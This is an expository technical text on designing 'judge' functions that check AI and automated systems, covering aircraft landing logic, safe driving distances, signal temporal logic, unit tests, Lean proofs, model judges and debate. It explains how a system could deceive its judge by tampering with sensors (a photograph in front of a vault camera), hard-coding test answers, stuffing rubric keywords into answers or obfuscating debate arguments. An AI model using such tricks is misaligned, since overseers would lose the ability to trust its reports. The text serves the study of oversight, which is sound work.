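| 0 | 770 m | right gear touches |
| 4 | 1,112 m | crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | left gear touches, which unlocks the spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 m | spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. One crew member and one passenger died.

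The logic worked as a judge that used strut loads and wheel speeds to determine whether to carry out a command. It blocked the reverse thrust command for 5 seconds while the aircraft rolled along the runway on one main gear, and the crew could not override it.

Here the reading did differ from that of an aircraft in flight, because one strut was compressed, but the rule required both to be. A rule that required only one would have released the spoilers up to 9 seconds earlier, before the aircraft had used another 755 metres of runway. It would also have released them on a landing where one wheel touches and the aircraft bounces back into the air. The designers had to risk releasing the spoilers either too late or too early. They chose to risk a late release, which was unusually dangerous on a runway covered in water with a strong wind behind the aircraft.

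The investigators considered the logic a lesser cause than incorrect decisions by the crew, who landed too fast and too far along the runway, with a tailwind well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, when they could still have gone around. They also cited the aircraft's design, which limited the use of the available braking systems. The report is inconsistent about which conditions applied to the wheel brakes. One passage excludes them from the strut and 72-knot conditions, but another attributes a delay of about 4 seconds to the time the wheels took to reach 72 knots.

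### Readings that the system can alter

The A320's logic could not control the struts it relied on, but an AI system that acts on the world may also be able to act on its own sensors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault filmed by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will record after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good. A judge that receives only the footage will accept a plan that puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the cameras, whether or not a thief then takes the real one. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* adds the case where someone replaces the diamond with a fake.

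A comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, explains why a system might end up with such a plan. Training that rewards good-looking observations rewards bad states that look good as much as good states, and controlling an observation can be easier than controlling everything else. This argument doesn't assume that the system has a motive for theft.

In the four-variable model, IN is a fixed fact about the sensors. If commands can change the sensors, the readings that a state can produce depend on what the system has already done. An empty vault could then produce footage of a diamond. A demonic judge has to allow for that possibility whenever it receives this footage, so it would reject the command "do nothing" even on a night when nothing has gone wrong.

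Christiano and colleagues look for the missing information inside the AI system. To predict the footage accurately, the model may need some internal representation of the photograph in front of the lens. The research problem is to train the model to report this honestly. Mechanistic anomaly detection, a related approach, looks for cases where the model reaches its usual prediction in an unusual way. If either worked reliably, a designer could add the result to the judge's context. ARC described its approach as unpolished. The designer would also need some reason to trust a report from the system being judged.

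Engineers have more conventional defences against outsiders who interfere with sensors. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a survey of environments for testing AI systems, lists several for false or delayed sensor data:

- authenticating the source of each reading
- preventing anyone from replaying old readings
- validating timestamps and keeping redundant clocks
- comparing different sensors for consistency

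The first three would not detect the photograph, because the camera is genuine and its images are new, even though they show the wrong thing. The survey similarly notes that a dataset may be malicious before anyone signs it. Comparing sensors is more promising. If the diamond rests on a scale, a thief or a badly chosen plan has to make both the scale and the camera give misleading readings. In the model, each extra sensor rules out some of the states consistent with the readings, but fewer if the system can alter that sensor too. The survey also warns that a detection method may work only for one kind of attack in one environment.

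*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor vulnerabilities, finds that crude interference often fails against AI systems that interpret sensor data, because they can still extract the useful information when corruption is limited. For instance, voice commands that an attacker injects with ultrasound do not easily pass a speaker-verification system. Attacks become more effective when they exploit weaknesses of the AI model itself. Researchers found that an object detector misclassified certain tiny clusters of points from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They then spoofed the lidar to produce such clusters. These attacks come from outsiders, but a system that searches over many plans for one with good footage may come across the judge's weaknesses without anyone designing an attack.

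Another option is to judge the command before it can alter the sensor, while the cameras still work. The designers can include "nothing blocks the cameras" in their description of a safe state and have the judge reject any command that might lead to a blocked camera. To apply this rule, the judge has to predict what each command will do.

### The general rule

Patcas and colleagues' version of J relates a command directly to its effects. They note that it has no internal states and does not deal explicitly with timing. To judge a moving system we need four things:

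- X(i), the set of states of the world consistent with the reading i
- W, the set of disturbances that the designers want to allow for, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' actions
- f(x, o, w), the state that follows when the system carries out command o in state x under disturbance w
- S, the set of safe states

The rule is then:

J(i, o) = True if and only if f(x, o, w) is in S for every x in X(i) and every w in W

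S should contain only states from which some acceptable command will remain available (see "Using the judge to block outputs"). For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) one metre behind another has not crashed, but it may no longer be able to avoid crashing.

The judge also has to halt, so it can't try every possibility in X(i) and W one at a time, because there are usually infinitely many. It needs a calculation that finds the worst case, and for many systems nobody has one that is both fast and exact. One example from road traffic is simple enough to work out by hand.

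### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They wrote it at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The intended objective is that the car never causes an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. In the general rule, those limits define W. They do not try to formalise "never have an accident", because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all swerve into it.

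For a car following another in a single lane, they assume that the lead car may suddenly brake as hard as a_max,brake. The following car may accelerate by up to a_max,accel during its response time ρ, and then brakes by at least a_min,brake until it stops. With the following car at speed v_r and the lead car at v_f, the smallest safe gap is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

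or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the following car accelerates by at most 3 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², and the lead car brakes by at most 8 m/s².

1. During the response time, the following car covers 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 15.375 m and reaches 31.5 m/s.
2. It then needs 31.5² / (2 × 4) = 124.03 m to stop, so it travels 139.41 m in all.
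3. The lead car stops in 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.25 m.
4. The gap must make up the difference, 139.41 − 56.25 = 83.16 m.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the following car brakes less hard than the lead car. After their speeds become equal, the lead car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose the sensor gives a gap of 85 m with an error of up to 3 m. The reading is above the limit, but the real gap may be as small as 82 m. At that gap, if the lead car braked as hard as the assumptions allow, the following car would need another 1.16 m to stop and would hit the lead car at about 3 m/s. The judge must therefore reject a command to continue at 30 m/s. It should accept a command to brake at 4 m/s² or more, the response RSS requires.

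With this sensor, the judge can accept the command to carry on only if the reading is at least 86.16 m. It may falsely reject that command at any real gap from 83.16 m to just under 89.16 m, depending on the error at the time. Speed errors also affect the required gap, which increases by 3.7 m if the lead car may be travelling at 29 m/s rather than 30 m/s.

RSS itself is slightly more lenient. Once the gap becomes unsafe, it allows the car its response time before requiring braking. A judge that receives a single reading cannot tell how long the gap has been unsafe, so its designers can either require braking at once or add a timer to the context.

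The verdict depends heavily on assumptions that the car cannot measure:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| none | 83.2 m |
| response time is 1 s | 111.4 m |
| following car can brake by at least 6 m/s² | 41.8 m |
| lead car may brake by up to 10 m/s² | 94.4 m |
| lead car may stop instantly | 139.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. If designers assume that the lead car can brake extremely hard, real braking will rarely exceed the assumption, but the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop almost instantly, and traffic cannot flow. If they assume weaker braking, the guarantee covers fewer situations. A car following at exactly 83.16 m may hit a lead car that brakes at 10 m/s², because its total stopping distance is 11.25 m too long. Although the formula comes from physics, the choice of a_max,brake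 is a judgment about what counts as reasonable driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what one driver may assume about another.

The wording of the rule also affects whether there is always a command the judge can accept. RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest. This works because all the limits restrict acceleration in the same direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. A car between a braking vehicle and a fast one behind it would then have to slow down and speed up at once, so the judge would reject every command.

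### The rule in signal temporal logic

RSS states its rules as equations of motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the RSS proposal does not formalise these rules in a logic that people could use to derive their consequences. The paper restates the rules in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, but deliberately leaves out the equations that govern the cars. Judging individual commands requires the numbers, which signal temporal logic (STL) retains.

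STL applies the operators of linear temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the gap is at least 80 m", and its operators carry time limits. G_[0,10] means "at every moment in the next 10 seconds" and F_[0,10] means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds". If d is the actual gap, the rule "keep a safe distance for the next 10 seconds" is:

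G_[0,10] (d − d_min ≥ 0)

Each STL formula also has a signed margin, often called its robustness. A positive margin means that the formula is true, and a negative one means that it is false. At zero, the margin alone does not settle the matter. The margin of a whole formula comes from the margins of its parts:

| Formula | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ k | x − k at time t |
| ¬φ | the margin of φ with its sign reversed |
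| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two margins |
| G_[a,b] φ | the smallest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F_[a,b] φ | the largest margin of φ from t + a to t + b |

Suppose the following car stays at 30 m/s while the lead car, 95 m ahead, slows gently by 1 m/s every second:

| Time | Gap | Lead car's speed | Required gap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 95.0 m | 30 m/s | 83.2 m | +11.8 m |
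| 1 s | 94.5 m | 29 m/s | 86.8 m | +7.7 m |
| 2 s | 93.0 m | 28 m/s | 90.4 m | +2.6 m |
| 3 s | 90.5 m | 27 m/s | 93.8 m | −3.3 m |

The gap has closed by only 4.5 m, but the margin has fallen by 15 m because the slower lead car could now stop in a shorter distance. The rule's margin is +2.6 m over the first two seconds, the smallest value so far, and −3.3 m over all three.

The margin makes sensor error easy to handle. If the speeds are exact and every measured gap is within 3 m of the real one, this rule's measured margin is within 3 m of the real margin. The judge can therefore accept a stretch of driving if the measured margin is at least 3 m. At 2 s the measured margin is only +2.6 m, so the judge has to reject the stretch even though the measured gap is still above the limit. The earlier reading of 85 m also fails, with a margin of +1.84 m.

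"Always keep a safe distance" is stricter than RSS, because another car may cut in and make the gap unsafe through no fault of the car behind. What RSS requires is the right response. If a is the following car's acceleration, its main part becomes:

G ( G_[0,0.5] (d < d_min) → F_[0.5,0.5] (a ≤ −4 ∨ v_r = 0) )

Whenever the gap has been unsafe for half a second, the car must then be braking at 4 m/s² or more, or have stopped. A second formula, G (d < d_min → a ≤ 3), limits acceleration during the response time.

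The margin of the first formula is harder to interpret because computing it means comparing a gap in metres with braking in metres per second squared and taking the larger or smaller number. A designer can first divide each quantity by a typical value, but the choice of typical values then affects the margin, though not whether the formula is true.

### When the model is wrong

All these verdicts depend on a model of which states fit a reading, which disturbances can happen and how the world responds to a command. For example, the single-lane rule assumes that cars never drive backwards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention a car that slows down on a hill and rolls back into the car behind it. The rear car could have kept the required distance all along, and a judge using this rule would then have accepted its driving.

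Driving data is an impractical substitute for a model. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would require starting again. A simulator can't simply replace road driving either, because it may predict the accident rate of one driving policy correctly and still be wrong about another. For example, the new policy might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator leaves out.

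A proof about the model has the same limit, including in the research programmes described in "Proving that a system always satisfies its judge", which pair a world model with a proof. However, designers can check the model's assumptions while the system runs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS distance rule do not collide in a mathematical model of their motion. Its method then translates the model into Python for simulation. Monitors derived from the model measure how well the simulated cars agree with it, and any counterexample is reported to the people who maintain the model.

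The same kind of monitor could run on a real car alongside the judge. If the model assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the car brakes at 9, the monitor can report that the assumption has failed. The report may come too late to prevent a collision, because the judge has already accepted a gap that was too short, but the designers could use it to correct the limit for later journeys.

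## Judging text

When an AI system outputs text, the judge receives all of it directly, without a sensor. The designers still have to decide how the judge should interpret it. Suppose a rail passenger asks an assistant to refund her £40 ticket, saying that her train never ran, when it actually ran 50 minutes late. The assistant outputs {"refund": 40, "reason": "the train did not run"} to a payment system that treats amounts as pence.

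| Read as | What the judge checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a string with a form | it is valid JSON, a standard data format, with a number and a reason | True |
| an answer to a request | it responds to the passenger's request for £40 | True |
| a claim about the world | the train did not run | False |
| a tool call with effects | the passenger receives £40 | False, she receives 40p |

The first check needs only the output, the second also needs the request, the third needs the railway's records, and the fourth needs a description of the payment system. The sentence "Your train ran 50 minutes late" would pass as a claim, but it is not valid JSON and triggers no payment. Designers who care about all four readings need a check for each.

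### Format checkers

A format checker is an ordinary program that examines the string. It can parse JSON, count words or search for a phrase, so it suits instructions such as "answer in under 100 words", and it takes almost no compute to run. The designers still have to settle details that the instruction leaves open. For example, a word counter treats "well-known" as one word if it splits text only at spaces, but as two if it also splits at hyphens.

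A format checker can't detect problems that don't show in the form of the text. The word "yes" repeated 99 times passes a limit of 100 words, and "We never give refunds" satisfies a rule that the answer must mention refunds. Format checkers are the right choice when another program will read the output or when the instruction is about form. They also make a good first stage because they take little compute, and there is no point in running a more compute-intensive judge on a tool call that the tool can't parse.

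### Reference answers

If someone already knows the right answer, the judge can compare the output with it. Here are three ways to do that for the question "What is 13 divided by 2?", with 6.5 as the stored answer:

| Output | Correct? | Same string | Contains "6.5" | Same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | yes | True | True | True |
| 13/2 | yes | False | False | True |
| The answer is 6.5 | yes | False | True | False |
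| 65, not 6.5 | no | False | True | False |

None of the three gets every row right. A common solution is to tell the system to put its final answer alone on the last line and then compare that line as a number.

Most of the effort goes into producing the correct answers, so this method suits exams and training sets better than new requests from users. It doesn't check how the system reached its answer, so a random guess at a four-option question passes a quarter of the time. It also works poorly when many answers are good, such as when someone asks for help naming a cat.

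### Unit tests

When the output is a program, the judge can run it. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an AI system writes a function to identify leap years, and the judge tests it on 2023 and 2024. A function that returns True for every multiple of 4 would pass, although it is wrong about 1900. Adding 1900 and 2000 to the tests exposes that mistake, but a function that just lists the four expected answers would still pass. Systems in training find solutions like this (see "Training a system against the judge").

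The judge has to run unvetted code, so it needs an isolated environment and a time limit. The same approach works for tool calls. If the judge runs the refund on a copy of the payment database and checks the passenger's balance, it will find the 40p.

Tests don't cover inputs that nobody tried or qualities that nobody measured, such as security. They can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring an exact error message that wasn't in the task description. Tests are a good choice when the output can be run and someone can state the expected results for a wide range of inputs.

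### Certificates

A judge can decide more questions if the system has to supply evidence with its answer. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself. If the system outputs only "yes", the judge has to search for factors. Dividing by each prime in turn, it would find the first factor, 83, on the 23rd try. If the system must also output the factors, 83 and 97, the judge needs only one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, multiplication is still quick, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

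The pair of factors is a certificate, an extra output that makes the answer easy to check. The judge must also check that both factors are greater than 1, because otherwise 1 × 7 would certify that 7 has factors other than 1 and itself.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the advantage in terms of two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A program can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate, or proof, that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding it takes far longer. Most computer scientists believe NP is the larger class, though nobody has proved it.

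Certificates may exist for only one of the two answers. As with the sorting program, one failing input shows that there is a bug, but no number of passed tests shows that there is none. If J requires a certificate for either answer, it will reject both when a program has no bugs but no proof of this is available. The designers can avoid this by having J also accept "don't know".

### Proof checkers

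A proof that a program works on every input would show that it has no bugs of that kind. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. A judge can accept a file if Lean accepts it and the file contains no extra axioms, which might assume the conclusion, and no "sorry", a placeholder that Lean allows in place of a proof.

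Checking a formal proof is usually quick, and one proof can cover infinitely many cases. But writing the theorem and every step of its proof formally takes a lot of work, so the method suits mathematics and software whose failure would do serious damage. A formal proof also need not follow the argument that a person gave for the theorem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats following that argument as a separate requirement, which matters to a teacher who wants to know whether a student's own argument works.

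Lean cannot determine whether the theorem is the one that people meant. Suppose the designers want a proof that a sorting program always returns its input in order. For a correct sorting program, Lean would accept proofs of all these statements:

| Statement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| For every list, the output is in order | the output may lose items |
| For every list with fewer than 0 items, the output is the input in order | there are no such lists |
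| For every list, the output equals the output | it is true of any program |

The instructions to the AI system in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describe such errors as the main failure of automatic translation into Lean. They tell the system to leave a faithful statement unproved rather than prove a weaker one.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems made mistakes when translating 227 theorem statements, without proofs, from university textbooks into Lean. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but a pair of model judges accepted only 57.7% as having the right meaning. Three people then read the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and found 54 of them wrong by majority vote. When the agent could revise its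 work using Lean's error messages, Lean accepted many more translations, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check of meaning.

A reference translation isn't enough to judge correctness either, because a theorem has many correct forms. In the same study, an automated search compared 183 pairs of translations that the model judges had accepted for the same theorem. It proved 113 pairs equivalent, including 67 whose wording differed and which a judge that compared strings would have falsely rejected. The search reached no conclusion about the other 70.

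Another approach is to test a statement by its consequences. If sorting always returns the input in order, then sorting a list of three items must return three items. The first statement in the table above does not imply this, which reveals the missing requirement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automates this test. A language model generates consequences that should and should not follow from the original sentence, and Lean tries to derive each one from the formal statement. On the paper's own benchmark, this caught 89.6% of the wrong translations and flagged 3.0% of the right ones. Lean's basic check caught 41.2% of the wrong translations, and an ordinary model judge caught 63.3%. The generated consequences still depend on a model's interpretation of the sentence, so a misinterpretation could affect both the translation and its test.

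### Classifiers trained on a written policy

Many requirements have no formal version. A company with a written policy against helping with crimes, for example, can have people or a stronger AI model label many answers according to the policy, then train a classifier to predict the labels. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal judge as V(S, x, y), which is 1 if answer y to prompt x is safe under the specifications S, and 0 otherwise. A trained classifier only approximates V, because it learned from examples.

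Once trained on labelled examples, a small classifier such as Llama Guard 3 takes fairly little compute to run. It suits large volumes of text under a policy that seldom changes. Companies also use such classifiers to block outputs, as described in "Using the judge to block outputs". The classifier may fail on kinds of text that were rare in its training examples, and changing the policy usually requires new labels and more training.

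A safety policy rules out harmful answers but usually doesn't require useful ones, so a refusal passes no matter what the question is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore add a second function, V_refuse, to the safety function V_safe. V_refuse is 1 if the answer is a refusal. For harmless prompts, the verdict is V_safe × (1 − V_refuse), so a refusal gets 0 even if it is safe. For harmful prompts, the verdict is V_safe alone. Someone has to decide beforehand which prompts are harmful.

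An empty answer creates the same difficulty. It harms nobody, so V_safe should accept it, and V_refuse might not count it as a refusal. An answer to a different question could also pass both functions. A format checker can catch the empty answer, but checking relevance requires a separate judge.

### Language models with a rubric

The most flexible method is to give a general-purpose language model a rubric, the input and the output, and ask it for a verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give the model a list of kinds of harm and tell it to write a short explanation and end with one of two fixed sentences, which call the response safe or unsafe. A program then reads the last sentence. If the model ends its reply any other way, J must still return a verdict, and False is the cautious default.

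The designers can change the requirement by editing the rubric, without training anything. However, every output requires a call to a large model, and the verdict depends on how that model interprets the rubric. The method suits requirements that people can explain in words but that no stricter method can express. It can also handle one part of a larger check, as in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), where Lean checks the proof and a model judges whether the theorem matches the original sentence.

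A model can give safe answers and still judge safety poorly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked models, before and after safety training, whether the answers in a test set were safe. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters gave safer answers, but its verdicts became less accurate. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters stayed close to random guessing. The reference verdicts came from Llama Guard 3, so these results measure agreement with a classifier rather than with people.

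### How well model judges agree with people

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models, which compared pairs of answers. One of their datasets, MT-Bench, records which answer human experts preferred, including ties. Another, JudgeBench, has labels for objective correctness. They report raw agreement and also Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

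κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Results for five of the models were:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement, without ties | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 |
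| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Chance agreement explains only part of the difference between the first two columns of figures, although Norman and colleagues give it as the reason. If chance agreement is one third, as they suggest, 84.9% agreement gives a κ of 0.77, not 0.51. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, so the judges probably did badly on those.

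The models' scores are similar on MT-Bench but differ widely on JudgeBench, so agreement with people's preferences is poor evidence that a model can recognise a correct solution. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and none of the models is newer than April 2026, so current judges may do better.

People also disagree with one another, so *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues report both for 59 outputs from another translation system. Pairs of human reviewers agreed 76% to 91% of the time. The automatic criterion, which required Lean and both model judges to accept, matched the human majority on 54 of the 59 outputs. The majority agreed with 44 of the criterion's 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

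Rejections can become less informative as the judged system improves. GPT-5.2, one of the two model judges in that study, also graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54, but a review found translation errors in only 4. That review relied on AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, though the same procedure had agreed well with human reviewers on earlier cases.

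Results on specialist work are mixed. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model judge with four legal experts on 50 generated appeal judgments and found a κ of 0.452 on the categorical verdict. It calls this agreement "substantial", but Norman and colleagues call a slightly higher κ, near 0.48, moderate.

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence, because they can share mistakes. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four model judges agreed closely on 250 responses (Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ, was 0.867). Four people rated how appropriate one model's verdicts were, and agreement was again high (a correlation of 0.82). Most of the remaining disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency. The people could see the verdicts they were rating, so they may have agreed more readily than if they had judged the responses from scratch.

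### Order, length and wording

A model that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 12.7% and 38.0%. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated the test, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Repeating a judgment therefore does not detect this bias, so designers also need to swap the answers.

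A judge J(i, o) receives one output, so this problem mainly arises if J also compares that output with a reference answer or another output. The designers can then run J with the two texts in each order and return True only if the output passes both times.

Length had little effect in the same study. For all 21 models, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But Norman and colleagues used English text and a single prompt template, and they warn against generalising to other rubrics. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several languages. Its measure of susceptibility to length was 0.075 in English and 0.250 in Hindi. In Swahili, the verdict stayed the same after a change of order only 48% of the time.

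Wording can affect a judge's verdict independently of content. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that model judges reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. It also warns that a system with access to the rubric can fill its answers with the rubric's keywords.

None of Norman and colleagues' three test procedures used empty or irrelevant answers. Designers can easily add three answers that a judge of helpfulness should reject: an empty string, a copy of the question, and a good answer to a different question.

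### Turning samples and scores into a verdict

A language model that samples its words may accept an answer on one run and reject the same answer on the next, so it is not yet a judge function. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 0 helps but may not be enough. At that setting, Norman and colleagues found a mean test–retest reliability of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where 1 means identical verdicts. Companies may also update the models they host without notice.

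To make verdicts more consistent, designers can run a fixed copy of the model with a fixed random seed, if the software then repeats its calculations exactly. They can also store the first verdict for each case and reuse it, or take a majority vote over several runs. If each run independently returns True with probability 0.8, the majority of five runs returns True with probability 0.94. At 0.55, five votes raise the probability only to 0.59, so borderline cases remain unstable. Voting also makes a frequent mistake more frequent. If True is the wrong verdict in the first example, voting raises the chance of a false acceptance from 80% to 94%.

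Many model judges return a score, and someone must choose a threshold to convert it to True or False. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues required a score of at least 9 out of 10 from both models. When they varied the threshold from 7 to 10 on the same translations, the proportion of statements that compiled but failed the check of meaning ranged from 24.7% to 37.9%.

A judge that gives several scores also needs a rule for combining them into True or False. *FaithSieve* (2026) scores a Lean translation on several aspects, including whether it has the right objects and whether each implication points the right way. Suppose a translation scores 1, 1, 1 and 0, with the 0 for a reversed implication. Its average is 0.75, so a threshold of 0.7 on the average would accept it. *FaithSieve* requires the total and every critical score to exceed the threshold, so it would reject this translation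 if the direction of implications is a critical aspect.

Some designs have a third verdict besides accept and reject. Mohammad and Sheikh accept a score of at least 0.93, reject anything below 0.78 and send the rest to a person. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a "not decidable" verdict for cases where the original text does not specify enough. A True-or-False judge has to return True or False in these cases too. Returning False for all of them avoids false acceptances but may reject many good answers.

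### Debate

Some questions are too hard for a judge to answer and have no short certificate it could check. For such questions, Irving and colleagues propose that two AI systems debate the answer while the judge decides who wins. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they illustrate with the example of counting primes.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to state how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until one number is left:

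| Range | Actual primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 25 | 26 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 11 |
| 75–99 | 4 | 5 |
| 88–99 | 2 | 3 |
| 94–99 | 1 | 2 |
| 94–96 | 0 | 1 |
| 95–96 | 0 | 1 |
| 95 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether 95 is prime. If Alice had started with 25, she could have told the truth at every step, and Bob would have had no error to find. Doubling the range adds only one round.

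Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge may need to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues consider a circuit of about a million logic gates. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads about 20 bits to locate the gate and 3 more to check it.

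These proofs assume that the debaters can solve any problem they need to and cannot falsify the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees the coin. In their small experiment, debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, choosing which pixels to show but unable to alter them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

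Debaters with limited computing power face the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one, even if both know it exists. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol in which an honest debater can win with bounded computation, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument instead of examining one part of it.

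*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter format. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability of being true. Alice wins only if she shows that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. The protocol therefore rejects a correct claim if every available argument for it depends on small changes in these probabilities. A July 2026 revision corrected the main theorem, which had defined this sensitivity incorrectly.

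Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show why it matters how sensitive an argument is to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice lists 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she lists only 50, a single wrong paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check them all. In the paper's new protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

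If the debaters break claims down three times and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance at each level, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. About 190 debates raise this to 95%, whereas examining every branch would require the judge to answer 970,299 final questions. Li and colleagues' protocol gives this guarantee for each question, while the earlier protocol gave it only on average. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only query human judgment as a black box.

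The theory also uses the black box to represent a correct final answer. Whether 95 is prime has a definite answer that the judge can work out. If the last question is whether a sentence is harmful, the debate has narrowed the case, but the judge still needs a definition of "harmful".

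## Turning a word such as "harm" into a computable condition

Suppose a hospital wants a judge that rejects any treatment that would harm the patient. Four different obstacles can stop its designers from writing one:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Translation: the formula does not mean what the sentence means | "No penicillin for allergic patients" becomes a formula that forbids penicillin for everyone |
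| Boundary: the word leaves some cases open | The hospital has never settled whether an hour of nausea counts as harm |
| Disagreement: people give different answers | One doctor is sure that it counts, and another is sure that it doesn't |
| Computability: the definition is exact, but no program can apply it | "Whatever the patient would call harm after unlimited reflection" |

Deciding what "harm" includes and making that definition computable need different solutions, though people often treat them as one problem. A better translator can't settle whether nausea counts as harm. A vote among doctors might settle it, but wouldn't make an uncomputable definition computable.

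### Errors in translation

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call the step from natural language to formal rules the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' formal translations described the same task as the original text. Such errors undermine every later check, because a verifier may correctly report that a plan satisfies the wrong formula.

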